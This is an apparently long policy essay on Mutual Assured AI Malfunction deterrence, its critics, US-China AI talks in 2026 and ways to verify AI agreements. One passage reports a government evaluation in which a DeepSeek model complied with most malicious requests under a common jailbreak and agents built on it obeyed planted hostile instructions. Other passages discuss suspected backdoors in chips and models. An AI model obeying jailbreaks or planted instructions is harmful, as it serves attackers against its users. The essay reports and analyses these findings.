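Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the point about China's small lag. They argue that a gap of a few months matters little at today's pace but could become decisive if AI took over the research. This is a good reply if AI-run research would be that fast, which nobody knows. They are also right that MAIM need not meet every condition for MAD, because it relies on stopping a project rather than punishing an attack.

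Their reply on red lines is only partly convincing. They distinguish recursion from today's research, in which AI assists people. But a laboratory could automate 60 per cent of its research one year and 90 per cent the next without announcing that it had crossed a line. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem.

They also argue that other threats could deter the sabotage. In 2018 an American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that attacking American data centres was too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really answer this. They use the same American threat to argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. If the threat protects the grid, it could also protect data centres, which would give Washington less reason to fear sabotage.

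### Would anyone see the danger in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the logic of MAIM but doubts that governments could observe each other well enough to use it. A false alarm might lead the United States to sabotage a harmless Chinese project, while a missed breakthrough might let China gain dominance before anyone reacted. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out his four reasons:

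- Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which it had built with far fewer resources than leading American models.
- A breakthrough could happen faster than spies could detect and confirm it.
- Spies would have to watch many laboratories, some with work spread over several sites.
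- Spying can itself cause a crisis, especially since information that shows how far a rival has got may also help the spy's own country to catch up.

Arnold also warns that each side might expect the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so conclude that it should attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "complaints about MAIM are often complaints about ASI [artificial superintelligence] races in general". They argue that governments will watch and misjudge one another whether or not anyone calls the result MAIM, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to talk and accept inspection. They also think recursion would take long enough for rivals to respond.

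The first part of this reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not solve the problem. Governments often misjudge each other, and a misjudgment does more harm if their policy is to attack based on it. Inspection could reduce these errors, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to develop out of deterrence. Governments would therefore have to rely on spying early on, when they understood each other's intentions least.

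A false alarm in the spring of 2026 shows how quickly bad intelligence can lead to military preparations. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to CNN reporting that Biddle recounts. A report that China had secretly started a recursion would be harder to check than one about a ship's cargo, which can be inspected.

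### Would the threat make war more likely?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the best-known argument that MAIM would be unstable. Mazarr restated it in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They think neither country could hit the hundreds of important AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. They also think neither would know when to attack, so both would watch for signs of a breakthrough "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

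They also doubt that the threat would stop a determined state, because giving up the project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a state and that losing its project, whether by stopping or through sabotage, is worth 0. Even if a rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the project, racing is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is better than stopping. If the attack also does 2 units of damage elsewhere, racing is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and stopping is better. Stopping would also look better if the rival agreed to stop too.

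Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if a state refuses to stop. The threat may steer the state away from the riskiest kinds of research, and the state will use up resources protecting its data centres. This is a fair answer to the claim that threats would achieve nothing. But to deter a state that would otherwise race, rivals have to threaten more than its AI project, and the more they threaten, the greater the danger of the war that Rehman and his colleagues fear.

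The RAND researchers call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. That argument depends on knowing that the rival is seeking dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state that protects its project heavily and rejects talks would confirm its "belligerent intentions". But a state that only feared sabotage would also have reason to protect its data centres. Iran's reluctance to disclose the location of its Isfahan plant could reflect either hostile intent or fear of sabotage.

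Hendrycks and Khoja concede that without cooperation "escalation is unavoidable", so their disagreement with RAND is over whether threats would lead to cooperation before they led to war. They argue that governments rarely accept inspection without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. The earlier history partly supports this, since fear of nuclear war helped produce arms control. But the treaties of 1972 and 1987 did not depend on a standing threat to sabotage the other side's factories, and Soviet and Iraqi officials resisted inspection partly because they feared what the other side would do with the information.

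### When leaders might attack first

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can at least match people. They ask when a state might go to war to stop a rival from getting it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND version of their paper, which names four variables:

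1. How large, fast and lasting a shift in power leaders expect
2. How well an attack would work
3. What it would cost
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to develop it will stay ahead. Leaders would also have to believe that they could attack without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. These conditions are hard to meet, and if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders may decide they have time to catch up.

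MAIM depends on some of the same beliefs. China would have a reason to sabotage an American project only if its leaders thought American superintelligence would leave them at America's mercy. If Hendrycks and colleagues persuade governments of this, they will make the threat of sabotage more credible, but by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning they will also make preventive war more likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a similar dilemma in deciding how hard to try to convince policymakers of AI's power.

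In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought that AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A simulation is only limited evidence, but it is worrying that the belief behind MAIM also made players want to act with fewer checks.

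Hendrycks and Khoja discuss preventive war, though they do not respond to Burdette and Demelash by name. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They argue that clear warnings and limited sabotage would give such a country a less drastic option. That may be right for a government that has already decided to act, but the weakest point in their reply is that it does not answer the worry that governments might otherwise never have made that decision.

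### Bluffing about progress and about sabotage

Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force because Americans who believed in it had a reason not to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would reverse that incentive. An unfinished superintelligence does not deter an attack and gives rivals a reason to attack before it is ready, so a state that expects sabotage is better off looking weak.

Arnold expects such deception. He writes that China might release false information to make its AI seem less advanced, and that this would be rational even though it would undermine MAIM. The United States would be tempted to do the same. Wildeford and Delaney mention an alternative to MAIM that combines deliberately obscuring American progress, stronger protection and a promise of massive retaliation.

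Hiding progress could make a race safer in the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that example leaves out sabotage. Under MAIM, a state that discovered its rival had been hiding progress might conclude that the rival was seeking dominance. Deception would also hurt honest states. Once rivals expected each other to understate their progress, a country with no secret project would struggle to prove it, as Iraq struggled to prove it had no weapons of mass destruction.

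Companies that were not thinking about sabotage would still be tempted to exaggerate, because promising rapid progress attracts investors and customers. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI could speed up AI research, and conclude that governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. A foreign intelligence agency could take a sales pitch just as seriously. A government might also claim that its project was too advanced to stop, hoping to make sabotage look pointless. But a rival that believed the claim might decide that it had one last chance to attack.

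States could bluff about sabotage as well. Wildeford and Delaney warn that Washington might mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. He thinks China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, though that would mean carrying out some attacks to make the threat of more believable. He also notes that China might merely claim to have tampered with an American model, which could make the United States reluctant to trust the model with military work. Such a claim would take almost no effort, but it could turn the next accidental malfunction into a crisis.

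### A lesser evil than an open race?

Delaney, who had helped to write one of the main critiques, reviewed the debate in December 2025 and took MAIM more seriously than its title there might suggest. He broke the prediction into three steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the previous ones had happened:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
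| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These numbers are one researcher's judgement. He also separates whether MAIM will happen from whether it should. The second question depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without a delay, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominated.

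A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates his comparison. Suppose researchers have a 50 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe in an open race and an 80 per cent chance if MAIM slows the race down. If a safe future led by America is worth 1, a safe future shared with China 0.8, and a war or an unsafe superintelligence 0, then the race is worth 0.5. MAIM is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it avoids war, so it is the better choice if its chance of causing one is below about 22 per cent. If researchers have a 70 per cent chance of success even in a race, the race is worth 0.7, and MAIM is worse even with no risk of war. People who think that racing would almost certainly end in disaster can therefore favour threats of sabotage without underestimating the danger of war.

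In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to advanced AI development, with signatories willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis asks what would have to change for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to deter anyone. He worries that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might take only days or weeks, so governments would need to draw the line much earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might be necessary and say that better inspection would help to enforce them.

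Unlike unilateral sabotage, Yudkowsky's proposal would have states first agree on a rule and then enforce it. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) also starts from an agreement, which states would publicly commit to enforcing with penalties larger than the violator's gain. Such an open rule would avoid much of the confusion over secret sabotage, though it would still need a way to detect violations.

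Others accept that an open race is extremely dangerous but do not think threats would fix it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have strong reason to fight before it arrives, so a country that races for security makes itself less secure. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, goes further and argues that the advantage of being first destroys deterrence. Each side would be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could. If so, threats of sabotage might cause the haste they were meant to prevent, because a developer that expected an attack would rush to finish before it came.

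### Protection and strikes in the debate of 2026

Unlike MAIM, most of the new proposals of 2026 tried to make sabotage harder. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while spreading out and protecting their own. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many steps, so neither side will face a single moment when it must attack or lose. He adds that neither government seems to be thinking in terms of MAIM so far. American officials assume they are ahead, and most reports suggest Chinese experts do not expect a sudden, decisive disadvantage.

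In April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommended making American AI more resilient, an approach modelled on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) urged Congress to better protect data centres because they had become more valuable targets for physical attack. Iran had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March.

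These measures conflict with MAIM, which requires each side to leave its most advanced projects open to attack. Which approach is safer depends mainly on whether war or loss of control is the greater danger. Protected data centres give a rival less reason to start a war, because an attack would probably fail. But if a reckless developer were about to lose control of a superintelligence, its defences would keep everyone else from stopping it.

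Military strikes became a public controversy after 27 August, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, released *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report's summary recommends that officials simulate a crisis to work out when and how Washington could halt a Chinese AGI project, but it does not call for strikes. Stokes did tell the government to prepare for "extreme measures", including strikes on Chinese data centres, according to SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026). But he also called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez reported in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

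Retellings left out much of this caution. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says critics widely condemned the recommendation as reckless. A headline on the Chinese site China.com, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), calls it "reckless in the extreme".

Stokes's proposal also differs from MAIM because he was considering how the United States might stop China, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want each country to accept that the other could stop it. His report also weakens the case for a strike, since it argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Chinese planners who saw only the headlines would have good reason to scatter or conceal their data centres, which would make it harder for American analysts to tell whether China was trying to build superintelligence.

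## Mistrust between the United States and China over AI agreements

While American analysts argued about strikes on Chinese data centres, the two governments agreed by early December 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, warn each other of serious AI incidents, and keep humans involved in military decisions. The public terms include no inspections, so they give neither side a way to check what the other is building.

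### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials later argued such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable case for talking, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal little.

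In July the talks seemed likely to collapse. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms were using advanced American chips illegally. Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could stop both the talks and the presidents' September meeting.

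Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. They then announced a channel for AI incidents and another session in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted a Chinese analyst who saw an effort to keep the relationship stable. The two governments used different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue".

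On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

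The incident channel is also vaguely defined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents the two sides must report, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel could reduce that danger only if the government receiving an explanation believes it.

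The accusations of theft have therefore not stopped the talks. The accusations may have kept the talks shallow, though there are other explanations. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May Bessent had said he doubted the two countries would be talking at all if China were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. A government that values its lead this much might refuse strict limits even if nobody had copied its models.

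### Suspect models and suspect chips

Bessent calls some Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers are using them to break into computers. There is some evidence that these models' safeguards have been weak. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government testing body, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. Under a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in their work.

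The testers worked for the American government, which is competing with China over AI, and the models they tested are now old. More importantly, the results show that the models were poorly protected, not that the Chinese government had set a trap. Such a trap is somewhat easier to look for when a model's weights are open, because outsiders can test the model on their own machines. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an agreement on dangerous models would have to apply before release.

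Chinese officials have a similar worry about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical proof.

The suspicion became easier to defend two weeks later, when a Reuters investigation found that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The operation hid American devices among the same hardware that many verification proposals would rely on, although the trackers were not backdoors in the chips and the officials were enforcing a public export ban.

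China's purchases are weaker evidence of its fears. Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China may buy with a licence, but he attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Chinese officials could want independence from American suppliers just to support those efforts.

### What inspectors would have to check

Countries that agree to limit dangerous AI would need to know how many advanced chips each of them has, where the chips are, and whether anyone has used them for a training run above the agreed size. They would also need to know whether the developer tested the finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

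Counting chips helps with training runs because computing power limits their size. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do, a site with 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Sixteen chips would take about five years. An inspector who knows that a site has only sixteen can therefore rule out a large run there without seeing the owner's code.

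Counting the chips at a large site is not enough, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would also need records of what the chips did. They could repeat a random sample of the recorded work on trusted machines and compare the results. If the owner had falsified 1 per cent of the records, checking 300 at random would catch at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This method can expose a dishonest owner only if the inspectors know about the chips involved.

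Safety tests are harder to verify. A developer could submit a weak model for testing and release a stronger one. To detect this, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model and later compare it with the released version. They would also have to agree with the developer on which tests matter and how much dangerous knowledge a tester may see.

### How ready the proposals are

The strictest detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what leading models already use. Governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient if governments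 adopted it at once, but they concede that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written for RAND, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification, meant to check large AI projects without exposing their secrets. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because the layers overlap, a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined attackers.

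*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. That processor could enforce a limit on training or confirm that a safety test took place. The design would be public so that rivals could examine it. Petrie and colleagues describe the system as technically challenging, and replacing or refitting the chips already in use would take time.

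Official plans in 2026 are much more modest. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this, according to EconoTimes. Governments could begin such exchanges now, but each would learn only what the other chose to report.

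Deception would affect each approach differently:

| Approach | Readiness | What deception would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips (Scher and colleagues) | Technically possible now, according to its designers | One hidden site would lead rivals to demand searches of many others |
| Attached devices (Baker and colleagues) | Needs development and testing | The host may think the devices are spying or could damage its chips |
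| Whistleblowers (Baker and colleagues) | Needs legal protection more than new technology | The host may call them foreign agents, and rivals may plant false ones |
| Secure enclosures (Petrie and colleagues) | Needs new hardware | A country may suspect a backdoor in any part it did not make |
| Sharing test methods and incident alerts | Agreed or planned, with few public details | A false report could discredit later true ones |

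### Whether past lies matter

Past deception should arguably make little difference, because verification is designed to catch cheating. The sampling example supports this view, since the inspector's 95 per cent chance does not depend on the owner's honesty. The Cold War also gives some support, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed their most intrusive missile treaty while an illegal Soviet radar was still standing.

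The opposing view is that inspectors can begin sampling only after the host lets them in. Before that, both sides must agree on what to count, exchange lists of sites and choose equipment that neither thinks the other has tampered with. A list of data centres would help inspectors, but Chinese officials may fear that it would also help anyone planning a strike.

Shared data could also become less trustworthy. Suppose Chinese experts wanted to test an American model by sending it questions over the internet. American security agencies have advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers to Chinese users suspected of copying them, so the experts could not be sure they were seeing the model's normal answers. The companies could solve this by giving testers direct access to the model, but that would expose more of its secrets.

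Verification can work even when a country lies about what it has built, provided inspectors can see enough to test its claims. It works less well when the lies involve the inspectors, devices or data it depends on. For example, a boast about an unfinished model would probably do less harm to a later agreement than a tracker hidden in a server. A chip count could help expose the boast, while the tracker gives the host country a reason to refuse foreign monitoring equipment.

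Designers could reduce this harm by having each country build its own copies of a device with a published design, and letting both countries take apart randomly chosen copies before the rest are installed. That would be slower and more expensive than buying one trusted product, and it would not reveal undeclared sites. Past deception therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, but not impossible. The added difficulty matters because neither government has yet shown much willingness to accept close monitoring.

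### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Giving a rival useful knowledge in return for restraint is the opposite of misleading it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a leader and a laggard racing towards an AI that would transform the balance of power. Both benefit from their research along the way, but some new technologies turn out to harm everyone when first deployed. Whoever finishes first gains a prize, and the other side suffers a loss.

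In their bargain, the laggard stops pursuing a dangerous type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, so it does not repeat the leader's mistakes. The two sides also duplicate less research, and both have more time to think before they deploy something risky.

If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stop racing, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments fail because the leader eventually has no reason to continue them. In an invented example, the leader would lose 10 units if the laggard returned to the race, so it pays 3 a year to prevent that. After several years of the leader's progress, the laggard is so far behind that the leader would lose only 1 unit if it returned, which is less than the annual payment. The laggard can foresee that the payments will stop, so it refuses the deal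 at the start.

Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks its promise. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep cooperating.

The bargain works only under certain conditions. If small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out as long as the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the laggard must be neither too close nor too far behind. A very close laggard presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one too far behind cannot force the leader to bargain. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring on both sides, according to the public summary of *The IAEA Solution*.

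The basic model assumes that each side knows what the other is doing and that both agree on what counts as a unit of research. Real governments would have to decide what research the leader must share. Stafford and Trager suggest that this might be all its research up to a certain date, or particular discoveries on a schedule.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think the help with civilian power influenced countries such as Egypt and Ukraine. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed, and that some critics believe the help spread weapons technology.

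Nobody has shown that the gap between American and Chinese AI falls within the range where such a bargain could work. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and his proposed exchange of testing methods would not require China to give up any line of research. Copying also makes a deal less attractive, because the United States has less to offer in return for Chinese developers' restraint if they can already obtain the abilities of American AI without permission.

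Deception could also undermine the bargain. If the leader exaggerated its lead, the laggard might conclude that its own threat to resume racing was worthless. It would then expect the leader to stop sharing, and would not sign. A laggard that had once received altered answers or flawed designs would also want to test each shared discovery before giving up anything for it.
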